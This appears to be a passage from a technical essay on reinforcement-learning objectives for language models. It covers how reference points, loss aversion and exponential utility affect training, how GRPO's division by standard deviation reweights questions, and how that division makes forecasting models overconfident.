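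The cancellation proof fails at step 2, which moves b outside the sum on the assumption that the baseline subtracts the same amount from every action. When losses count double, that amount depends on the action. If b is slightly above 0, the sure −0.2 always falls below the baseline, so its weighted value drops by 2b. The coin flip falls below the baseline only half the time, so its weighted value drops by 1.5b on average.

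Training favors the sure −0.2 only when b lies between −0.6 and 0.2. Outside that range, too much of the gap between the coin flip's two outcomes lies on one side of the kink, so doubling the losses doesn't outweigh the flip's higher average. If b is below −1 or above 1, all three outcomes are on the same side, and the agent ranks the options by their averages.

In practice, the baseline is usually an average that changes as the agent learns, such as the mean reward of a large group of answers. With a kink, such a baseline can make an agent's early habits permanent. Suppose the sure option instead gives a reward of −0.3, and let b be the current policy's average reward. If the agent flips the coin with probability q, then b = −0.3 × (1 − q). The flip scores −0.5 − 1.5b and the sure option scores −0.6 − 2b, so the flip scores higher when b is above −0.2, which means q is above 1/3.

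An agent that starts out flipping the coin half the time therefore learns always to flip it, while one that starts out flipping it a quarter of the time learns never to. This happens because each agent's reference point adapts to its own average reward, and the alternative is compared with that. The lock-in that Chung and colleagues studied came from unlucky samples, but this divergence would occur even if both agents followed the expected update exactly.

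When the only rewards are 0 and 1, none of this can change the ranking of answers to a question, because the answer with the better chance of a 1 ranks higher for any increasing u and any b. Unequal weights can still change how training proceeds. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. They either multiplied or divided the positive advantages by 10 and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right.

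Dividing by 10, which gives failures relatively more weight, produced higher pass@k than ordinary GRPO on three benchmarks, and the model's answers grew more varied during training. But late in training, the number of questions the model could not solve at all suddenly rose. Multiplying by 10 made the answers much less varied and lowered pass@k at large k. A right answer ranks above a wrong one under all three weightings, so these are effects on exploration.

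### Training on prospect theory itself

The doubled advantages are a simple case of Lepel and Barakat's method, with b in place of their reference point x₀. The full method also distorts probabilities, so the weight on a sampled return depends on the returns the current policy usually gets. The method cuts a gain into thin slices and multiplies each slice by the slope of the probability curve at the chance of exceeding that slice. It treats losses the same way. It estimates these chances by sampling a second batch of episodes and sorting their returns.

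Lepel and Barakat compared three agents on two small problems. In the first, the agent chooses between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of gaining 5 or 0. In the second, it chooses between a sure loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or 0. The prospect-theory agent had a reference point (x₀) of 0, an exponent of 0.6 and a loss factor of 2.5 in both problems. Of the other two agents, one maximized average reward and the other had a risk-averse exponential utility.

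| Agent | Sure 2, or 5 or 0 | Sure −2, or −5 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | gamble | sure −2 |
| Exponential utility | sure 2 | sure −2 |
| Prospect theory | sure 2 | gamble |

Only the prospect-theory agent switches to gambling when the outcomes are losses, as people do. But this experiment changes the outcomes and keeps the reference point fixed, so it doesn't quite test whether moving the reference point alone would change the agent's choice. Moving x₀ to −5 in the second problem would make the sure −2 a gain worth 1.93 and the gamble worth at most 1.31, so the agent would switch to the sure −2.

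Lepel and Barakat varied x₀ in a simulation of Bitcoin trading and report that a lower x₀ led to a higher prospect-theory value. It's hard to learn much from this result because the value measures returns relative to x₀, so lowering x₀ would raise it even if the agent made exactly the same trades.

In a task with several steps, the reference point applies to the total reward, so the best action can depend on what the agent has already collected. Suppose the reference point x₀ is 0 and the last choice of an episode is between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0. An agent that has collected nothing should take the sure 2. An agent that is 5 down would finish at −3 with the sure 2 and at either 0 or −5 with the gamble, so it should gamble for the chance to break even. Lepel and Barakat prove that the best policy needs only the current state, the time and the running total as inputs. With probability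 distortion, it may also have to choose actions at random.

An agent trained this way and shown its running total can keep a form of reference dependence after training, because the total is part of its input. Its choice between the same two final options then depends on its past winnings. Those winnings also change the final totals, so the agent's choices still follow a fixed rule about totals.

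### Bounded, loss-averse advantages in MDP-GRPO

Language-model training has borrowed the shape of prospect theory's value function for a different purpose, to keep updates stable. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) trains models to follow instructions with one to six constraints that a program can check, such as a forbidden word or a required ending. The reward r is the fraction of constraints that the answer satisfies. An instruction with four constraints therefore has five possible rewards, which is enough for the function's change in slope between losses and gains to matter.

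The method computes two advantages for each answer. One is GRPO's usual advantage z. The other measures the reward from a fixed anchor of 0.5:

δ = 2√C × (r − 0.5),

where C is the number of constraints. Each advantage v, whether z or δ, then goes through the function

1.25 × tanh(0.8v) if v ≥ 0, and 2 × tanh(0.8v) if v < 0.

Tanh is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. A small shortfall therefore counts 1.6 times as much as an equal gain, and every advantage stays between −2 and 1.25. The final advantage is usually 80% shaped z and 20% shaped δ.

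Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues argue that the policy-gradient theorem permits the anchor because it doesn't depend on the sampled answer, though they acknowledge a bias compared with GRPO. Their argument holds for δ before shaping, when 0.5 is an ordinary baseline, but not after tanh and the unequal factors are applied.

Suppose an instruction has four constraints and the model can open its answer in two ways. The steady opening always leads to two satisfied constraints, and the erratic one leads to one or three with equal probability. On the shaped δ alone, with the anchor at 0.5, the steady opening scores 0 and the erratic one averages (0.83 − 1.33)/2 = −0.25, so training favors the steady opening. If the anchor moves to 1, any answer that misses a constraint counts as a loss. The steady opening then scores −1.84 and the erratic one averages (−1.97 − 1.33)/2 = −1.65, so training favors the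 erratic opening. The shaped δ therefore has a genuine reference point. The shaped z also has a kink, but at the group mean, which moves with the model's own performance.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues measured the share of answers that satisfied every constraint, but didn't test whether their models became more cautious. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, with groups of eight answers, shaping alone raised this share from 62.4% under GRPO to 65.8% for Gemma, and from 58.5% to 61.3% for Llama. Across both models, three benchmarks and groups of four or eight, shaping helped in 9 of 12 comparisons, with changes ranging from −1.6 to +3.4 percentage points. With groups of eight, the full method, which adds the anchor and samples answers at several levels of randomness, did slightly worse on IFEval than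 shaping alone.

They also tried reversing the factors so that gains counted for more. Because this brought no consistent improvement in training reward, they attribute the benefit to loss aversion rather than to the limits on update size. That is plausible, but all these versions differed little in reward. Loss-averse shaping also made the model drift further from its starting point, so they needed a stronger penalty on drift after below-average answers.

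In a separate run without the shaping, the anchor was raised to halfway between the group mean and a perfect score. The model drifted far from its starting point, its answers became much more random, and its reward fell. Without shaping, the anchor is simply subtracted from the reward, so this looks more like instability from a high baseline than a new preference.

### Exponential utility has no reference point

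A curved function doesn't always turn a baseline into a reference point. The exception is the exponential, which Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use in a variant of GRPO called Risk-Sensitive GRPO. For each question, the method maximizes

(1/β) × log(average of e^(βR)).

As β approaches 0, the objective becomes the average reward. A positive β favors spread in the rewards, and a negative β penalizes it. For small β, the objective is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. For very large positive β, it approaches the best possible reward. With β = 2, a coin flip for +1 or −1 is worth 0.66, so the agent prefers it to a sure 0.5. With β = −2, the flip is worth −0.66, so the agent prefers a sure loss of 0.5.

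Now subtract a baseline b from every reward. Because

e^(β(R − b)) = e^(−βb) × e^(βR),

every exponential changes by the same factor. With β = 2 and b = −2, the factor is about 55 for the coin flip and for the sure option alike, so the ranking stays the same. Taking the logarithm turns the factor into a subtraction of b from both values. The agent has a strong risk attitude, but moving the comparison point never changes its choice.

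The advantage that Jiang and colleagues use makes the cancellation visible:

A = (1/β) × (e^(βR) / (group average of e^(βR)) − 1).

The factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it disappears from every sampled group. An ordinary baseline cancels only on average.

Among continuous, increasing utility functions, only linear and exponential ones preserve an agent's preferences when every possible total shifts by the same amount. This explains a 2014 result by Bäuerle and Rieder, cited by Lepel and Barakat, that these are the functions for which an agent maximizing the expected utility of its total reward can ignore what it has already collected. Past rewards shift every possible total by the same amount, as a baseline does. For example, an agent with exponential utility that has lost 5 makes the same last choice as one that has broken even.

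Jiang and colleagues chose a positive β to encourage exploration. They first tested it on a problem with 100 actions, where the best action earned 1 and the agent's initial policy was concentrated around another that earned 0.6. The agent stayed at 0.6 with β = 0 but reached 1 with β of 4 or more. Every action had a fixed reward, so no action was risky and the best policy was the same for every β. The exponential helped because it gave much more weight to the rare samples that earned more than 0.6. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β makes the next expected step increase the probability of the best action, which a step on average reward doesn't always do. But raising β further eventually makes that increase smaller.

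They then trained five language models on mathematics problems, mostly with β = 2. Average pass@32 over six benchmarks was about 4 percentage points higher than with GRPO without spread normalization. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one training set, pass@32 rose from 45.3% to 48.3% and single-answer accuracy from 26.6% to 28.6%. For a smaller model, pass@32 rose from 37.5% to 42.0%, while single-answer accuracy barely changed. When allowed several hundred attempts per question, two of the five models still did no better than before training.

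These gains don't require the models to have acquired a taste for gambling. As *CurveRL* (2026) works out, when rewards are 0 or 1 and a question's success rate is p, the objective becomes

(1/β) × log(1 − p + p × e^β),

which always rises with p. On any single question, the risk-seeking model and the ordinary one both want the highest chance of a right answer. What changes is how much each question counts. With β = 2, raising a success rate that is close to 0 counts about 7.4 times as much as raising one that is close to 1, so training spends more of its effort on hard questions.

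## GRPO on tasks marked right or wrong

A checker usually marks a mathematics answer or a piece of code right or wrong, so the reward is 1 or 0. On such tasks, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes how much each question counts in training, as the exponential objective also does.

### From a success rate to an arcsine

Let p be the chance that the model answers a given question correctly. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, the group's own mean and standard deviation come close to these values, and the average update follows in four steps:

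1. The average of (R − p) × ∇ log π is ∇p, because the baseline cancels and the average reward is p.
2. GRPO divides every advantage by √(p(1 − p)), so its average update is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)).
3. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)).
4. By the chain rule, GRPO's average update is therefore the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so it performs gradient ascent on p itself. In October 2025, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*) and Davis and Recht (*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*) both derived the arcsine result, which holds when the model takes one training step on each batch of fresh answers. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek designed GRPO to take several steps per batch, where the samples come from a slightly older policy and the result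 no longer holds exactly.

Statisticians have long used the same formula to keep the variance of an observed proportion roughly constant. If a model answers a question G times, its observed success rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/G, which is largest at p = 0.5. Twice the arcsine of the square root of that rate has a variance of about 1/G for almost any p.

### Groups of realistic size

Many training runs use groups of only 8 or 16. Bay and Yearick show that if k of G answers are right, GRPO's step on that question is exactly

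(√(k(G − k))/G) × (average gradient of the right answers − average gradient of the wrong ones),

where each gradient is that of an answer's log-probability. The first factor is the group's standard deviation. On average the step is shorter than the large-group formula predicts, by a factor of about 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). With groups of eight and p = 0.5, the true factor is 93%. At p = 0.05 it is only 54%, and the approximation, which gives 67%, has begun to fail because so many groups contain no right answer. Reaching 95% takes 11 answers at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05.

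Davis and Recht prove a more general result that holds for any group size. It covers any method that weights an answer by whether it is right and how many of the other answers are right. When s of the others are right, a right answer gets weight b and a wrong one gets weight a. The other answers are independent of this one, so its average contribution is (b − a) × ∇p. Averaging over s, whose distribution depends only on p, gives a function of p times ∇p, which is the gradient of some function h(p). If right answers get more weight than wrong ones, h increases with p.

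The table gives h for four methods in large groups. It also shows how much an extra percentage point of success counts at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, compared with p = 0.5.

| Method | h(p) | Weight at 0.05 | Weight at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Averaging over right answers only | log p | 10 | 0.53 |
| GRPO with the variance as divisor | log(p/(1 − p)) | 5.3 | 5.3 |

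In small groups, GRPO's row looks more like Dr. GRPO's. With two or three answers, every group that contains both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only lengthens the steps, and GRPO performs gradient ascent on p. For larger groups, a bound in *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) implies that the weight on ∇p rises toward √(G − 1) as p approaches 0. For groups of eight, this limit is 2.65, compared with a weight of 1.86 at p = 0.5. An extra point on a nearly impossible question therefore counts at most 1.43 times as much as an extra point on one with p = 0.5. This maximum ratio is about 4 for groups of 64, and the large-group formula gives it no upper limit.

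### Why the ranking within a question stays the same

As with unequal weights for gains and losses, applying an increasing transform u to a 0/1 reward doesn't change how methods for solving a question rank. A method that succeeds with probability p has an expected score of u(0) + p × (u(1) − u(0)), which rises with p. Applying an increasing function h to the success rates afterwards also preserves this order.

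The choice between a sure 50 and a coin flip for 0 or 100 had three outcomes, and the agent's risk attitude depended on where it valued 50 relative to 0 and 100. A task marked right or wrong has only two outcomes, so there is no middle value that could express a risk attitude. The success rate determines the whole reward distribution, including its mean and spread. A method that succeeds 40% of the time has the same spread as one that succeeds 60% of the time, but it is worse under every increasing transform of the reward.

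Davis and Recht conclude that when the training set has a single question, maximizing any increasing h is equivalent to maximizing p, the probability of a correct answer. Even with many questions, a model flexible enough to answer them all would reach p = 1 on each, whichever h it was trained to maximize.

The argument fails when rewards can take more than two values. Engineers often penalize a model for drifting from a reference model, and some subtract this penalty from the reward before normalizing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) shows that this changes the objective. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only in their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Yao and colleagues instead compute the advantage from the checker's marks and add the penalty afterwards. Partial credit and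 forecast scores also take more than two values, and *AlphaBet* (2026) found that the division made a forecasting model's stated probabilities worse.

### Trading one question against another

All the questions share the model's parameters, so a training step that raises the success rate on one can lower it on another. When this happens, the shape of h matters. Suppose training could lead to either of two sets of success rates on a pair of questions.

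| Success rates | Average rate | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.10 | **0.100** | **0.644** |
| 0.01 and 0.20 | **0.105** | **0.564** |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | **0.900** | **2.498** |
| 0.99 and 0.80 | **0.895** | **2.578** |

GRPO's objective ranks both pairs in the opposite order from the average. Below 0.5 the arcsine curve flattens as p rises, so going from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.443, while falling from 0.20 to 0.10 subtracts only 0.284. Above 0.5 the curve steepens, so going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds more than falling from 0.90 to 0.80 subtracts. GRPO thus favors even results when both questions are hard and uneven results when both are easy.

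These trades depend on large groups. With groups of eight, Davis and Recht's exact formula gives 0.2478 for (0.10, 0.10) and 0.2475 for (0.01, 0.20), almost a tie, and the high pair is equally close. With groups of two or three, GRPO gives the same ranking as the average.

None of this involves a reference point. If a designer adds 100 to every reward, the group mean rises by 100, the spread stays the same, and every advantage is unchanged. Marking answers −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 also leaves the advantages unchanged. The curve's bend does change direction at p = 0.5, but that point comes from the formula for the spread, so the designer cannot move it by changing what counts as zero.

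Bay and Yearick tested how much the division matters on real questions using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with a Llama model's success rates over 64 attempts. Questions with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would get 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

That simulation gave each of 6,000 questions one parameter of its own. After 150 steps, the model's average success rate on the quarter of questions that began hardest was 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. This is a difference in learning speed, because training on one question doesn't affect the others when they share no parameters. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also at least doubles every advantage, since the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is never above 0.5. This may account for part of the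 gap.

### The likeness to human probability weighting

Prospect theory's probability weighting curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, a shape often called an inverse S. GRPO's arcsine has the same shape, and when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is close to the curve Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains in 1992.

| Probability | GRPO's rescaled curve | Human weight for gains |
|---|---|---|
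| 1% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 42.1% |
| 90% | 79.5% | 71.2% |
| 99% | 93.6% | 91.2% |

In prospect theory, however, the weight multiplies the value of a prize, so it can change a choice between prizes of different sizes. A person with these estimates values a 10% chance of 100 at 0.186 × 100^0.88 = 10.7 and a sure 12 at 12^0.88 = 8.9, so they take the gamble despite its lower average. GRPO's curve has no such effect on a question marked right or wrong, because the only prize is a right answer.

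GRPO also applies its curve to each question before averaging. Suppose a person wins a prize if the model correctly answers a question picked at random from two. Success rates of 0.10 and 0.10 give this person a 10% chance of winning, and rates of 0.01 and 0.20 give a 10.5% chance. Someone who applies any increasing weighting curve to the overall chance will prefer the second pair, but GRPO with large groups scores the first pair higher.

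### Why GRPO does not maximize a mean-to-spread ratio

GRPO can look like a method for maximizing the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare returns with risk, because both involve dividing by a standard deviation. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) define the ratio in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* as the average reward minus a risk-free reward, divided by the standard deviation. An agent that maximizes it may give up some average reward for steadier results.

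Write J for the average reward, V for its variance, and take the risk-free reward as 0. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, give the gradient of the ratio as

(1/√V) × (∇J − (J/2V) × ∇V).

GRPO's average update in large groups is only ∇J/√V. It omits the term for how a change in the policy would change the standard deviation of the rewards, because the training code computes the standard deviation from the sampled rewards and then treats it as a constant. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show this in their formula with a "stop-gradient" operator.

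The missing term can reverse the direction of training when rewards take more than two values. Suppose a steady opening leads to a reward of 9 or 11 with equal chances, and an erratic one leads to 6 or 18 with equal chances. The steady opening has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the erratic one has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6, so their ratios of mean to standard deviation are 10 and 2. A model that uses each opening half the time has J = 11 and V = 19.5. As it shifts toward the erratic opening, the first term in the brackets contributes +2 and the second about −9.9. The full gradient therefore favors the steady opening, while GRPO, which omits the second term, favors the erratic one.

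The ratio also has a genuine reference point, which GRPO's objective lacks. If the designer measures the average from 10 instead of 0, the two ratios become 0 and 1/3, and the erratic opening has the higher ratio even though the possible outcomes are the same. In GRPO, subtracting the group mean cancels any such number.

With rewards of 0 and 1, and the average measured from 0, the ratio is √(p/(1 − p)). This increases with p, so it ranks answers within a question as GRPO does, but it weights questions much less evenly. A small increase in the success rate at p = 0.95 counts about 23 times as much as the same increase at p = 0.5, compared with 2.3 times for GRPO.

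### The dispute over normalization

The argument against the division is that it causes the difficulty bias identified in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Reinforcement learning commonly normalizes advantages, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, so that every question gets the same scaling. GRPO scales each question separately. *What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, still presents this as a flaw and Dr. GRPO as the repair, arguing that questions whose answers are evenly split between right and wrong carry the most information.

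Evenly split groups still get the strongest push under GRPO. In a group of eight with one right answer, that answer has a large advantage, but only one answer gets it. By Bay and Yearick's formula, GRPO multiplies the contrast between right and wrong answers by 0.33 for this group and by 0.5 for an even split. Dr. GRPO multiplies it by 0.11 and 0.25. The lopsided group's multiplier is therefore 66% of the even group's under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

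Ge and colleagues defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose a step size for each question. An optimizer can safely take longer steps where the objective curves less. In their simplified model, with one right answer per question and exact gradients, they prove that the curvature of a question's success rate is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. Over a whole step, the limit is proportional to the standard deviation. The division therefore gives longer steps to questions where they are safer.

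They then compare how fast the two methods are guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient vanishes. GRPO's bound is the bound for plain REINFORCE multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over questions and training steps. GRPO has the better guarantee when that average is below 0.4. If every question stayed at p = 0.5, the average would be 0.5 and GRPO's guarantee would be worse. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the multiplier fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47. (A better guarantee does not prove that training is actually faster.)

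The theorem assumes that the gradients of different questions are perpendicular, so that improving performance on one question does not hurt performance on another. This assumption removes the trade-offs behind the difficulty bias, leaving only a difference in speed. When gradients overlap, a longer step for one question can worsen performance on others, and the criticism applies. In Ge and colleagues' training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the gradients were nearly perpendicular at first but became more coupled.

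They also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that avoids the choice. It keeps the normalized step but samples each question with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. On average, this sampling cancels the division by the standard deviation, so IS-GRPO optimizes the average success rate, as Dr. GRPO does.

The GSM8K experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of eight answers. The division made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training accuracy with it was about 3 percentage points higher on the easier questions and about 7 points higher on the harder ones. The gap later narrowed but did not close. The division also helped a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the harder problems of another dataset, MATH, when it was evaluated on a separate test, though this was a single run. When the training set included the easier MATH problems,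 most of which the model could already solve, dividing by question, dividing by batch and not dividing all ended within one standard deviation of each other across three runs, and IS-GRPO kept a small lead.

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong produce no update, and some methods discard them. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that in the remaining, mixed groups, the mean is on average higher than the true success rate p for hard questions and lower for easy ones. With p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the average success rate in mixed groups is 17.6%. When p is below 1/8, the mean is too high in every mixed group, because at least one answer in eight must be right. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

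This does less damage to the training objective than it seems to. Yang and colleagues state that the group mean is unbiased if all groups are counted. A group with only wrong answers adds zero to the update whether the designer keeps or drops it, and Okonkwo and colleagues show that filtering out such groups only rescales the expected objective. Yang and colleagues report better results on five mathematics benchmarks from a correction that gives hard questions more weight, but the extra weight could help even if the bias is harmless.

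Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested such weights in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 2.5%. GRPO reached about 74%, as did a method equivalent to Dr. GRPO and one that divides by the variance. Weightings that favored hard questions over easy ones reached about 80%, though they also learned from groups with no right answer. Two further experiments, with models that already solved 30–40% of their problems, showed no meaningful difference between GRPO, the equivalent of Dr. GRPO and the weightings that favored hard questions.

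## Training forecasters on events decided by chance

The score on a forecasting question depends on both the probability the model states and whether the event happens, whereas the mark on a mathematics question depends only on what the model writes. "Chance" here means everything the model cannot work out from the information it has, so it includes the result of an election as well as the roll of a die. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group of answers, which changes how much each question counts when answers are marked right or wrong. When the answers are forecasts, this division can also change which answer to a single question the training favors.

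### Overconfident forecasts under GRPO

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied a task they call probability prediction. The model reads a question and states a probability q that the answer is yes. The training data give only a yes or a no for each question, never the true probability p. The reward is the log-likelihood of what happened:

log q if the event happens, and log(1 − q) if it doesn't.

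The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the highest average score by stating the true probability. If an event has a probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.61 on average. A forecast of 0.99 averages −1.39, because it scores −4.61 each time the event doesn't happen.

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true rate of yes answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was only a table of adjustable parameters, one for each pairing of a category with a forecast from 0.01 to 0.99, so it could represent the right answer perfectly.

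In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, predicted the results of a published study in which biologists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes one at a time. The model received a gene and a list of 15 marker genes for a pattern of cell activity. It then stated a probability from 1% to 99% that turning down the gene would strongly affect that pattern. Bereket and Leskovec balanced the data so that half the answers were yes, and tested the model on genes it had not seen in training.

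They compared GRPO, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gap between the mean forecast in each bin and how often the answer was yes. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

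| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, GRPO learned to forecast 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below, which explains the numbers in its row. Rates spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so a forecast of 0.99 is too high by 0.24 on average. Accuracy doesn't suffer, because 0.51 and 0.99 are on the same side of 50%. But GRPO gives a 55% event and a 95% event the same forecast. The chance that a question that resolved yes gets a higher forecast than one that resolved no (counting ties as half) was 0.75 under GRPO and 0.82 under the other methods. In the CRISPR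 experiment, the figures were 0.69 and 0.72.

Stale samples cannot be the cause, because GRPO's results on the artificial data were nearly the same whether it made one update or ten per batch of fresh samples.

GRPO's CRISPR figure of 0.292 comes from a model trained past its best point. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other three methods at the training step with the best validation score, which was step 180 for all three. GRPO's validation score began to fall early in training, but they evaluated it at step 180 too, to see where it was heading. An engineer who stopped the GRPO run at its best point would have got a better-calibrated model.

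### Why the forecasts run to the extremes

All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the training code computes the spread of their scores after that outcome is known. The spread it divides by therefore depends on whether the event happens.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half of a group's answers are 0.7 and half are 0.8. The table shows the advantage of the 0.8 answers.

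| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.067 | −0.203 | −0.014 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, answering 0.8 gains a little 70% of the time and loses three times as much the other 30%, so training correctly favors 0.7. The division makes the gain and the loss both equal to 1, so training favors 0.8, which gains more often than it loses. The same arithmetic would favor 0.99 over 0.98.

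That calculation is exact for any group with only two different forecasts. For groups with more than two, a similar result holds when the forecasts are close together. Let the forecasts cluster near some value c, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which a forecast exceeds the group's average.

1. If the event happens, higher forecasts score better. Over a short range the score rises at a nearly constant rate, so the gaps between scores are proportional to the gaps between forecasts.
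2. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores cancels that rate, which leaves an advantage of z.
3. If the event doesn't happen, higher forecasts score worse, at a different rate. The division cancels this rate too and leaves −z.
4. The average advantage is p × z − (1 − p) × z = (2p − 1) × z.

The push toward higher forecasts is therefore proportional to 2p − 1, which is positive when the event is more likely than not and negative when it is less likely than not. The push doesn't depend on c, so it doesn't weaken as the forecasts approach the true probability p. The forecasts move past p and continue until they reach 0 or 1.

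Without the division, the log-likelihood reward gives a push proportional to

(p − c) / (c × (1 − c)),

which is zero when c = p. Forecasts below the truth rise and forecasts above it fall.

A reward equal to minus the absolute gap between the forecast and the outcome would produce the same push of 2p − 1. Absolute error is a textbook example of an improper scoring rule. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and who loses a dollar for each point of absolute error, minimizes their expected loss by forecasting 100%. So a designer who chooses a proper scoring rule can end up training on an improper one once the forecasts have bunched together.

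Choosing a different proper scoring rule doesn't help either. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages for the Brier reward, which is minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and found the same bias. They expected other proper rules to behave similarly but left the general case open. For clustered forecasts, the derivation covers those rules too, because it relies only on the score rising with the forecast when the event happens and falling with it when the event doesn't.

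GRPO's error is smaller when forecasts are far apart. Bereket and Leskovec computed its average advantages in groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with probability 0.7. When the forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the advantages were close to correct because, by symmetry, the rewards have the same spread whichever outcome occurs. When the forecasts were concentrated around 0.7, GRPO gave too much advantage to those that were too high, and this error was larger when they were concentrated near 1. A model that starts out undecided may therefore move toward the true probability at first and overshoot later, which would fit the early peak in GRPO's validation score on the CRISPR data.

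*AlphaBet* describes the same effect as a false target. In large groups, the division affects the average update as if each outcome's true probability were divided by the spread of scores under that outcome, and the results were then rescaled to sum to 1. For two outcomes and clustered forecasts, the odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If p = 0.7 and the forecasts are at 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target is about 0.93, so it is always ahead of them.

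### Forecasts of real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, encountered this problem with questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions, along with news headlines from before the forecast date. They used a Brier reward and groups of four, and the model saw each question once, in chronological order.

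After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance. A second run dropped the division but kept the other settings, and only 7.9% of its forecasts were that extreme. For a third run, Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 machine-generated questions and guardrails, which are penalties for gibberish, stray non-English text and missing explanations. In that run, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, but comparing this figure with the other two doesn't test the effect of the division, because the data and the reward had also changed.

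Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the extra questions. The company had an interest in showing that its training pipeline works, but no obvious interest in whether GRPO divides by the spread.

A forecaster can reasonably make a large share of extreme forecasts, since many questions on betting sites have nearly certain answers. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that the market was more than 80% confident on 45% of 126 Polymarket questions, and right on 95% of those. The 7.9% share of extreme forecasts may therefore have been too low. Some answers from the run without the division also switched between English and Chinese or broke off into fragments.

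*AlphaBet* provides a better test of the division. Its experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, which searched dated news articles before making each forecast. They compared GRPO with and without the division, once with a Brier reward and once with a logarithmic one. With both rewards, the division made the forecasts progressively worse on both scores, while the share of questions on which the model's top choice was right stayed about the same. The division mostly harmed reliability, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and did little harm to the model's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Bereket and Leskovec's results show the same pattern.

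Many of these questions had more than two possible outcomes. The false target can then be flatter than the true probabilities, or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on the spreads. The forecasts in *AlphaBet*'s runs became too sharp.

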